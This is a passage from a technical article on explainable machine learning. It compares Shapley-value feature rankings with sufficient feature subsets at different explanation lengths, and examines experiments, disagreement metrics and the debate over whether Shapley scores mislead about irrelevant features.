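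3. That sum is at least as large as the corresponding sum for the best k-subset, which in turn is at least 1 − c times that subset's value.

With c = 0.2, the top-k set keeps at least 64% of the best value at every length. With c = 0.5, the guarantee falls to 25%, and with full redundancy (c = 1) there is no guarantee. The top-k set often keeps more than the guaranteed share. In the example with three agency reports, c is 1, but the top-k set always keeps at least 62% of the best value.

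Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper proves that with at least four players, the top-k set can be the worst set of its size, even if v has diminishing returns. For instance, suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 7 each alone, and players 3 and 4 are worth 5 each. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 8, while every other pair and every larger set is worth 9. The Shapley values are 2.5 for players 1 and 2 and 2 for the others, so the top pair is the only pair worth less than 9. But it still has 89% of the best value. Because the worst set of its size can be only slightly worse than the best, this theorem is less damaging than the example with groups of duplicates.

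### Choosing features one at a time

At each step, a greedy search adds the feature that raises v most when combined with those already chosen. Choosing 10 features out of 61 this way requires 565 values of v, compared with 90 billion for an exhaustive search.

If v is 0 for the empty set, never falls when we add a feature, and has diminishing returns, the greedy set is worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best k-subset. Chi and colleagues rely on this classical result for their selection method. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020) uses the result to propose an alternative to Shapley values whose k largest shares always add up to at least 63% of the best value.

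The proof bounds the shortfall, which is the best k-subset's value minus the greedy set's value. Adding the whole best subset to the greedy set would remove the shortfall. With diminishing returns, at least one of those k features removes at least 1/k of it when added alone, and the greedy choice removes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original. The guaranteed share of the best value is 100% at k = 1, 75% at k = 2 and 70% at k = 3, and it approaches 63% as k increases.

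Explanations of single predictions often don't meet these conditions. In the original loan example, high savings add 1/8 on their own, 1/4 after the clean record and 0 after income, so returns can increase or diminish depending on which features are already included. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the probability of sufficiency for a single prediction has neither increasing nor diminishing returns in general, even when all inputs are equally likely. The average of this probability over all predictions has increasing returns when features are independent, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply there either.

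The identity-check example shows how badly a greedy search can fail. No single check raises the value at first, so the search picks savings, the job and the tenancy. It then has to add all three checks before the value rises again. At k = 5 the greedy list has a gap of 0.50, while the Shapley list has none.

*Cooperative Game Theoretic Solution Concepts for top-k Problems* (2014) combines the two approaches to choose nodes in a network. It picks the node with the highest Shapley value first. After each choice, it recomputes the scores using only orders that begin with the nodes already chosen. Applied to features, this lowers the score of a redundant feature once we have chosen its duplicate and raises the score of one that completes a combination. The table compares the gaps for the three methods.

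| Example | Method | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | Shapley list | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | | | | |
| | Greedy | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | | | | |
| | Recomputed Shapley | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| Three agency reports | Shapley list | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| | Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Recomputed Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
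| Identity checks | Shapley list | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| | Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| | Recomputed Shapley | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Recomputing the scores produces the best possible list in all three cases, but three small examples don't show that it always will. It also requires a new set of Shapley estimates for every feature in the explanation, and the final list no longer has one fixed score per feature.

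### Measuring disagreement at different lengths

Measuring the sufficiency gap requires finding the best k-subset, which takes a lot of computation. Comparing the features in two explanations is easier. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, who said they typically look at the top 5 to 10 features. The researchers then defined several measures of agreement between two scoring methods. One measure, feature agreement, is the overlap between the two methods' top-k sets, with features ranked by absolute score.

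Overlap tends to rise with k even if the two explanations are unrelated. If we choose two sets of k features at random from n, each feature in the first set has a probability of k/n of being in the second, so the sets share k/n of their features on average. When k is more than n/2, the sets must share at least 2k − n features, because there are only n to choose from.

The table applies both figures to the example with three agency reports.

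| k | Actual overlap | Average for random sets | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 25% |
| 5 | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% | 83% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overlap rises from 33% at k = 3 to 83% at k = 6, but this does not show growing agreement. The overlap is below the average for random sets at each of these lengths, and at k = 5 and k = 6 it is as low as it can be. Krishna and colleagues' main comparison on a dataset about reoffending used the top five of seven features, so two unrelated rankings would have an average feature agreement of 71%. A fair comparison between lengths has to account for the overlap expected by chance, for example by reporting how far the observed overlap is above or below k/n.

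Rank agreement is stricter than overlap. It counts only features that have the same position in both lists, again divided by k. For two random orders, its average is 1/n at every length, so it has no built-in tendency to rise. Suppose one method ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. At k = 4, the overlap is 100% but rank agreement is 50%. On the reoffending data, rank agreement fell as k increased, but this doesn't show that the methods chose increasingly different sets. We also can't use rank agreement directly to compare Shapley values with a sufficient subset, because the features in a subset have no order.

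Ties can change the overlap without affecting the gap. At k = 1 in the table, one analyst might compare A1 with A1 and report 100% overlap, while another might compare A1 with A2 and report 0%. The gap is 0 either way, because the reports are interchangeable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy. That works for a correlation between two full rankings, but here all three reports would have rank 2 and none would qualify as the top feature. Reporting the lowest and highest overlap that different tie-breaks can produce is safer. Sampling error causes a similar problem when scores are close, because new estimates can reorder the features and change both the overlap and the gap.

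## What have experiments found at different lengths?

In 2021, Watson and colleagues measured the sufficiency gap on two real datasets by comparing SHAP's top-k sets with the best k-subsets for k = 1 to 9. They found the best subsets with LENS, their exhaustive search.

One dataset describes German loan applicants by nine features, such as age, savings and the length of the loan. A tree ensemble predicts whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk, with 71% accuracy. The other dataset, SpamAssassin, consists of emails, again split into parts such as the subject line. The paper's overview lists the same kind of tree ensemble for the emails, but its appendix describes a neural network with 98.3% accuracy. The researchers explained 50 loan predictions and 25 email predictions.

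They calculated v(S) by taking other cases from the data, giving them the original case's values for the features in S, and measuring the share that then got the same prediction as the original case. This is the marginal version of v.

On both datasets, the LENS subsets had a higher average probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top-k sets. The gap can never be negative, so the only finding is its size. Watson and colleagues plot the averages as curves with 95% confidence intervals and don't discuss whether the gap widens with k.

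LENS reportedly did better at every length, but for the loan applicants this can be true only up to k = 8, because the gap is always 0 once all nine features are included.

Chance can also make the gap look larger than it is, especially at middle lengths. With nine features, there are 9 sets of one feature, 126 sets of four and 9 sets of eight. If we estimate v from a sample and pick the set with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high. For example, suppose all sets of a given size have a true v of 0.8, and we test each on 100 separate hybrids. On average, the best of 9 sets would have an estimated v of about 0.86, and the best of 126 about 0.90. The bias would be smaller if the sets shared the same reference cases, because their errors would be similar. Testing the winning sets on new cases would remove the bias, but Watson and colleagues don't describe doing this.

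They also don't say whether they ranked SHAP's features by signed or absolute scores, or whether SHAP filled in missing features from the same reference cases. Either choice could change the size of the gap.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing the original case's values for k features with those of a reference case and measuring how often the prediction changed. The best subset of k features by this measure can't do worse than SHAP's top k either.

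How many features are sufficient depends heavily on how we replace the others. In one negative film review of seven words, Anchors needed six words to preserve the prediction with a precision of 0.95, while with LENS either of two words was enough by itself. Anchors replaced the other words at random, and LENS replaced each of them with the same unknown-word marker.

### Testing the top three features with counterfactuals

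Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest are necessary or sufficient, but didn't search for better subsets. They used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that get a different prediction. For each of the top three features, they measured two things:

- **Necessity** is how often changing only that feature produces a counterfactual.
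- **Sufficiency** is how much the success rate falls when that feature must stay fixed and all the others can change. If the feature guaranteed the prediction, no counterfactual would exist and the rate would fall to zero.

The researchers used two programs to find counterfactuals. DiCE looks for several that differ from one another, while the other program, based on work by Wachter and colleagues, looks for one close to the original case and must be rerun to find more. The researchers explained 200 predictions from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (8 features), on whether people earn more than $50,000; LendingClub (8 features), on whether borrowers repay; and a version of the German credit data with 20 features.

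On the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced a counterfactual. The results for Adult-Income were similar but less extreme. On both datasets, sufficiency was close to zero, because holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented the programs from finding counterfactuals.

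LendingClub was different because one feature dominated, the loan grade, which is the company's own rating of how likely a borrower is to repay. LIME ranked it first for 98% of cases and SHAP for 73%. When the researchers asked for only one counterfactual per case, changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced one. Even here, the top feature's sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE.

These results concern the first, second and third features separately; in an appendix, the researchers tested the top one, two and three features as sets. Larger sets were more necessary, but even changing all three features didn't always produce the required number of counterfactuals. Sufficiency stayed about as low as before, whether the set had one feature or three.

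This result doesn't show that SHAP chose the wrong three features. The test comes close to requiring logical sufficiency, because the programs actively search for changes that alter the prediction. Few sets of three features would pass when the other 17 can change. To tell whether the result comes from SHAP's choice or from the limit of three features, we would need the score of the best three, as in Watson and colleagues' experiment. The necessity results have the same problem, since they compare changing one feature with changing 5 or 17.

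The necessity scores also depend on how many counterfactuals the researchers requested, which ranged from one to eight. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals. If the researchers requested eight, the grade's necessity can't exceed 75%, however strongly the grade affects the prediction.

SHAP's results also depend on its baseline. Mothilal and colleagues replaced missing features with their median values, and they warn that this may have limited SHAP. They illustrate the effect by explaining the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 for a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features ranging from 0 to 1.

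| Missing features filled in by | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Median values | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Draws from the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |

With the median baseline, x₂ is 0.5, so x₁ = 1 is just enough to reach the threshold (0.45 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5) and gets all the credit. When x₂ is drawn from the data instead, x₁ = 1 is enough only about half the time. A counterfactual search would show that x₁ is not sufficient, because the output changes when x₂ falls below 0.5. SHAP's ranking can therefore be right for its baseline and still fail the counterfactual test.

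The researchers also explained a model that predicts hospital admissions from more than 200 features. SHAP ranked demographic features highest and LIME ranked patients' complaints highest, while scores based on how often DiCE changed each feature gave more weight to triage information. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applied Mothilal and colleagues' approach to data used to assess oil and gas prospects. In some cases, ranking features by SHAP or LIME score again gave a different order from ranking them by necessity or sufficiency.

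### Between sufficiency and necessity

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats sufficiency and necessity as two ends of a scale. A set's sufficiency error is the distance between v(S) and the prediction. Its necessity error is the distance between the average prediction and the value of all the features outside the set. Within a size limit, the method looks for the set that minimizes

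α × sufficiency error + (1 − α) × necessity error.

The total counts only the sufficiency error when α = 1 and only the necessity error when α = 0. For values in between, a total of ε guarantees that the sufficiency error is at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α), so a low total keeps both errors low.

For the loan applicant with high income, high savings and no past default, income alone has a sufficiency error of 0 but a necessity error of 3/8, because the other two features still guarantee approval. Income and savings together also have a sufficiency error of 0, but a lower necessity error of 1/8. With α = 1/2, the total errors are 3/16 for income and 1/16 for the pair.

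The paper connects this total to a Shapley value by treating the set as one player and all the remaining features as another. Two players can arrive in only two orders:

1. If the set arrives first, it adds v(S) − v(∅). For the loan applicant, this is the full 3/8 minus the sufficiency error.
2. If it arrives second, it adds v(N) minus the value of the remaining features. This is 3/8 minus the necessity error.

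The set's Shapley value is the average of the two, which equals 3/8 minus the total error at α = 1/2. This is 3/16 for income and 5/16 for income and savings. For other kinds of output, the paper measures payoffs by closeness to the prediction and proves that the Shapley value is at least as large as the corresponding figure.

A set with a low total error therefore has a high Shapley value when treated as a single player. But this game doesn't measure how the set's members would score separately. Even a set containing only income has a different value in this game (3/16) than in the usual game with three players (5/24). The theorem doesn't imply that the features with the highest individual Shapley values form a good set.

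The paper's experiments on tabular data used size limits of 3, 6 and 9 out of 10 features. The models were a linear regression on artificial data and a random forest that predicted whether Californians earned over $50,000, with about 81% accuracy. The researchers filled in missing features with values sampled conditionally. For 100 cases per model, they measured how much the chosen set of features changed as α rose from 0 to 1.

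| Size limit | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The set changed steadily | The set changed steadily |
| 6 | It changed quickly at first, then slowly | It changed quickly at first, then slowly |
| 9 | It changed little until α = 0.8, then sharply | It changed in much the same way as at size 3 |

The table compares necessary sets with increasingly sufficient ones, not with SHAP's top features. But the two models behaved differently at size 9, which shows that the effect of length can differ between models.

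In the image experiments, the researchers scored pixels with several methods, including the Shapley-based GradientSHAP and h-Shap, and kept the pixels that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold shortens the explanation, but the same threshold can leave different numbers of pixels for different methods. They compared these explanations with sets of pixels from methods that directly optimize sufficiency, necessity or both.

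One experiment used 20 brain scans in which a neural network had detected bleeding. With thresholds below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, many scoring methods produced sufficient sets. Above 0.1, only the methods that directly optimized sufficiency, alone or with necessity, kept finding small sufficient sets. The paper describes the scoring methods' sets below 0.1 as smaller than those from direct optimization, but it cites lower values of −log(size), which would mean the sets were larger. None of the scoring methods found necessary sets. The sufficient sets included one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them. The necessary sets included at least part of every area.

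In the other experiment, the model classified 100 photos of faces as smiling. Many scoring methods produced sets about as sufficient as those from direct optimization over a wide range of thresholds, but their sets became less sufficient and less necessary as they got smaller. The method trained for necessity produced more sufficient sets than the method trained for sufficiency, which the researchers attribute to the necessity method's sets being slightly larger. A fair comparison between methods therefore has to match the number of pixels as well as the threshold.

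### Choosing which words to keep

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explained text classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model. They gave all the methods the same size limits, allowing explanations to keep up to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). For each dataset, they used 500 test cases and trained ten models with different random seeds.

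The experiments measured the model's confidence in its original prediction, first with the full text and then with only the selected tokens. They hid the other tokens by blocking the model's attention to them. The score is the drop in confidence, in percentage points, so lower is better.

The comparison included LIME, which scores tokens, and Anchors, which looks for a sufficient rule. It did not include SHAP. The researchers also tested methods that search for the best set directly. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best. Their own method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries similar ones, switching whenever the result improves. Each method could typically run the model about 1,000 times per explanation.

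Ordinary models are not trained on texts with most of their words hidden, so their predictions for such texts can depend on chance features of training. The researchers therefore trained a second group of models on both full and shortened texts. This reduced accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The table shows the results for these models, averaged over the four lengths.

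| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −1.6 | 6.1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −14.9 | 3.0 | −12.7 | −20.3 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.4 | 6.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −5.9 | 3.3 | −6.0 | −9.8 |

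Parallel Local Search beat LIME by between 2 and 13 points. Across both groups of models, even random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. But Anchors, which also looks for sufficient sets, did worse than LIME on all five datasets in the table. It looks for sets that almost always preserve the prediction and apply to many similar cases, rather than sets that keep the model's confidence highest. Optimizing the same measure that the researchers used to score the results helped the other searches.

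LIME did better on a measure closer to necessity, which is how much removing the selected tokens lowers the model's confidence. For the models trained on shortened texts, LIME beat random search on this measure in four of the five datasets.

Negative numbers in the table mean that the model was more confident with part of the text than with all of it. On Evidence Inference, the sets from Parallel Local Search raised confidence by 20 points on average. Adding features can therefore lower v, but the upper limit on the gap in the previous section assumed that it never does. If the aim is to reproduce the model's original confidence, a set that overshoots it by 20 points isn't the best choice.

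Whether the models had been trained on texts with words removed also had a large effect. On SNLI, keeping only the best word sets found by random search lowered confidence by 15.4 points in models trained on shortened texts, but raised it by 1.5 points in ordinary models. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models make it easier to find a few words that push confidence close to 100%, even though the model didn't learn to rely on those words.

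The results are averages over the four lengths, so they don't show whether the advantage of searching grew as explanations got longer. They also measure the gap for LIME, and the gap for SHAP could be larger or smaller.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, extended direct search by using beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step, to optimize sufficiency and related measures. It performed strongly. They asked why anyone would use LIME, which optimizes something else, if these measures define a good explanation. Researchers still use sufficiency, the measure in Hase and colleagues' experiments, to judge scoring methods. For example, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines it as the confidence lost when a model sees only the top k features.

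### Agreement between score lists

Most experiments that vary k compare two lists of scores, not a list with a sufficient subset. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Besides feature agreement and rank agreement, they used four other measures:

- **Sign agreement** counts the features that are in both top-k sets and have the same sign.
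- **Signed rank agreement** also requires them to have the same position.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of a chosen group of features in the two lists.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of pairs in that group that both lists put in the same order.

On the reoffending data, which has seven features, the researchers explained 1,482 predictions from each model. With so few features, they could calculate the Shapley values from all 128 coalitions. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k increased, so the lists matched more often near the top than further down.

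The lists agreed less on the German credit data, which has 20 features. The comparison used 200 test cases and covered 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the features. Some of the difference is due to chance, because the average rank agreement of random lists is 1/7 with seven features and 1/20 with 20.

For 7,600 news texts, the researchers set k = 11, a quarter of the average text length. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Agreement was much higher for photographs split into regions, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. But when the features were individual pixels, the rank correlation between two of the gradient methods was only 0.001. Agreement therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on k.

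The researchers also asked 25 people to compare pairs of explanations for predictions about reoffending. Each explanation showed all seven features, so feature agreement was always 100%. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the case where the two rankings were most alike. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When participants thought KernelSHAP disagreed with another explanation, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. They often justified their choices by the theory behind a method, how recent it was, or how well the explanation matched their intuition. These preferences are weak evidence of which explanation described the model better.

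Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both use the same value function and baseline. A basic gradient method and KernelSHAP measure different things, so we should expect different scores. This limits what we can learn about the Shapley value itself from Krishna and colleagues' results. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and group the features the same way, then comparing how they handle missing features.

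*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also compared score lists, using average SHAP and LIME scores for 100 test cases from a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but agreed much less on the order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no overall relationship. If this figure covers the eight shared features, the methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. The feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh in SHAP's list, so the methods disagreed about the most important feature despite 80% overlap at k = 10.

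SHAP explanations can also vary between runs on the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same predictions, changing only the random seed. The top feature often changed between runs on one dataset but was more stable on two smaller ones. The researchers also varied k, the number of top features compared, to check that the disagreement wasn't specific to the top three. Using more background cases to fill in missing features didn't always make the runs agree more. Repeating the SHAP calculation and measuring the sufficiency gap each time would show how much of the gap comes from sampling error.

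## Is a Shapley score wrong if no sufficient subset needs the feature?

Shapley scores and sufficient subsets can differ without either being wrong. Since 2023, however, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued that many of the differences are errors in the Shapley scores. Their first paper on this, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), reports that exact Shapley values can give the top rank to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction. Because these values are exact, more careful sampling wouldn't fix the ranking.

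A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The second loan applicant has a low income, high savings and no past default. The only abductive explanation for the approval is high savings together with no past default, so the low income is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. We therefore never need such a feature to guarantee the prediction or to change it. They conclude that its Shapley score should be 0.

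### A score of 0 for the feature that fixes the output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's simplest counterexample, from *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), is a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain has both features at 1, and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

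| Features kept | Possible outputs | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second. Each order has a weight of one half, so feature 1's Shapley value is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Yet feature 1 alone guarantees the output, and feature 2 is irrelevant. Feature 1 raises the expected output to 1 in one order and lowers it to 1 in the other, and these changes cancel in the average.

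The example depends on how far the output can move before we count it as changed. The paper sets this tolerance at 0.5, but 3/2 is exactly 0.5 away from 1, so under the paper's definition feature 2 would also be sufficient, and therefore relevant. Any smaller tolerance avoids the problem. Létoffé and colleagues require equal outputs when they reuse the tree in their 2026 overview.

To build such examples, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, start with a model in which the features that matter are obvious, then choose its outputs for other inputs so that the averages give misleading scores. Suppose the tree's outputs when feature 1 is 0 are a and b instead of −1/2 and 3/2. Feature 1 then scores (4 − a − 3b)/8, and feature 2 scores (b − a)/8. Feature 1 scores exactly 0 only if a + 3b = 4, which would rarely happen by chance. But the irrelevant feature can outscore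 the relevant one in absolute value over a wide range, such as any b between 1 and 5/2 when a = −1/2.

### How often it happens

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common such cases are. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes about a million function-input pairs. The table compares scores by absolute value.

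| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign | 11.65% | 1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

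Irrelevant features therefore commonly get non-zero scores but rarely rank first. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages don't show how often these problems occur in trained models.

Their example of the rarest problem works like an alarm that sounds only if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors detects something. Here the alarm is on, but no sensor detects anything, so it is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is on, so the switch is irrelevant. But if we code sounding as 1, the switch scores 0.172 and each sensor scores −0.120. The switch has the largest score in absolute value because an alarm that is on is more likely to sound than one that may be off.

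The sign matters greatly here. If we code the explained outcome, silence, as 1, all the signs reverse and the switch comes last in the signed ranking. The table shows the probability of silence for the top-k sets under both rankings.

| k | Ranked by signed score | v | Ranked by absolute score | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sensor | 3/4 | Switch | 5/8 |
| 2 | Two sensors | 3/4 | Switch, one sensor | 1/2 |
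| 3 | Three sensors | 1 | Switch, two sensors | 1/2 |
| 4 | All | 1 | All | 1 |

The signed ranking finds the best set at every length, including the only minimal sufficient subset at k = 3. The absolute ranking falls short by 1/8, 1/4 and then 1/2 before the difference returns to 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the sign as a defence because the switch neither helps keep the alarm silent nor helps make it sound from this position. The switch is irrelevant by their definition, but someone choosing a short explanation by signed score would still get the right sensors. The sign doesn't always help, since in about 1% of cases the irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one of the same sign.

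*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, an irrelevant feature can have the highest absolute score. The construction amounts to adding more sensors to the alarm. The paper also proves that at least 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3 functions of n features give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score. For n = 4, this lower bound is 249, while the full count is 65,320. The theorem shows that there are many such functions, but not what share of all functions they make up.

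The problem also occurs in decision trees that other researchers had published. One diagnoses a disease from nine features, such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness. Huang and Marques-Silva found an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 151 of its 768 possible cases (19.7%). In a tree that predicts whether a fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases. In five decision diagrams that they built from benchmark datasets, it happened in 11.5% to 33.3% of cases.

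In one of the medical cases, the patient's age guarantees the diagnosis when combined with either where the patient lives or the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant, but its score of −0.143 is larger in magnitude than the 0.045 for the absence of vomiting, which is relevant.

The problem also occurs in continuous models. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues give a two-feature model that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. It has the same four values of v as the regression tree, and so the same scores of 0 and 1/4.

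### The case for the scores

One reply is that Shapley values measure something other than sufficiency. In the regression tree, learning the value of feature 2 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. The scores of 0 and 1/4 correctly divide the overall increase from 3/4 to 1, although they don't show which feature guarantees the result.

The second loan applicant shows why an irrelevant feature's score can be useful. The Shapley values are 7/24 for high savings, 7/24 for the clean record and −5/24 for low income. If we know only that income is low, the probability of approval falls from 5/8 to 1/4. The negative score, which the three critics would call misleading, shows that the applicant was approved despite a low income. The sufficient subset leaves this out. The missing petechiae are a similar case. Huang and Marques-Silva found another patient, classified by the same tree, for whom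 the presence of petechiae alone guaranteed the diagnosis, so it makes sense for their absence to count against it.

Another reply is that Shapley's axioms don't require a score to be 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The null-player axiom gives a score of 0 to a feature that never changes v, but feature 2 in the tree does change v. The axiom also doesn't imply the reverse, that a feature with a score of 0 never changes v. Létoffé and colleagues present the rule as a property that value functions should have, and they define "misleading" as breaking it. The examples prove that Shapley scores can mislead under that definition, but they can't show that we should accept it.

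Critics answer that supporters of Shapley values promised more. Huang and Marques-Silva cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They take "no influence" to mean irrelevance, whereas the axiom requires only that the feature never change v. This is a fair criticism of how people describe the scores. A user who sees a score of 0 may well conclude that changing the feature would make no difference, which would be badly wrong for the regression tree.

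Huang and Marques-Silva also object that no proof connects Shapley values to any property of explanations. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, 2023) proves such a connection to statistical tests of whether a feature still affects the output once we know certain others. For yes-or-no predictions, a feature's marginal contributions set upper and lower limits on the expected p-values of these tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature had no effect. This gives the scores a statistical meaning but doesn't make them measures of sufficiency.

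The third reply is that, under strict sufficiency, a subset can fail because of an input that may never occur. Suppose no real case has feature 1 at 0 and feature 2 at 1, and the other three inputs are equally common. If we count only real cases, feature 2 alone guarantees an output of 1, so it is relevant. With conditional draws, v is 1/2 when nothing is known and 1 for every other coalition, so the two features score 1/4 each. The two methods now agree, although the model has not changed. But choosing realistic inputs is a problem for both methods, because unrealistic inputs can also distort Shapley values. The critics' calculations treat all combinations as equally likely for both.

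Some of these objections appeared in comments on the earlier papers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* discloses that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and recommends that readers look at the public reviews. Huang and Marques-Silva defend their definition of relevance by noting that logic researchers have used it since the 1990s. They add that an irrelevant feature stays irrelevant if we accept only the smallest sufficient subsets as explanations. These points show that the definition is well established, but they don't settle whether a score should measure guarantees or changes in the expected output.

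### Changing the game instead of the formula

The critics would keep Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v, not to the formula. Filling in missing features from a fixed baseline doesn't solve it, as their example shows. The model outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, and otherwise outputs twice feature 2. For an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), v is 0 with no features kept, 1 with only feature 1, 2 with only feature 2, and 1 with both. Feature 1 is enough to guarantee the output, but its Shapley score is 0 and feature 2's is 1.

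A modest change replaces the expected output with the probability that the output stays the same, called the probability of sufficiency. In the regression tree, v then becomes 1/2 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1/2 with feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 0, as the critics want. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small trees from their earlier work by running SHAP on whether the prediction stayed the same. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none.

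Much of the problem in those trees therefore came from averaging numerical outputs, or class labels treated as numbers. But the modification isn't guaranteed to fix the problem. The alarm already has a yes-or-no output, so the modification only changes the sign of its scores.

Their full repair makes v all or nothing:

v(S) = 1 if S is logically sufficient, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which it completes a sufficient set. For the first loan applicant, income does so in four of the six orders, and savings and the clean record each do so in one. The table compares these scores with the usual ones.

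| Applicant | Version of v | Income | Savings | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (high income) | Expected output | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| | Sufficient or not | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Second (low income) | Expected output | −5/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |
| | Sufficient or not | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Political scientists use the same calculation, called the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

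We can see in two steps why only irrelevant features now score 0:

1. Adding features never makes a logically sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and nothing can cancel. A feature scores 0 only if it never completes a sufficient set.
2. If a feature does complete one, some minimal sufficient subset inside that set must include it, since otherwise the set would already have been sufficient. Conversely, every member of a minimal sufficient subset completes it when it comes last.

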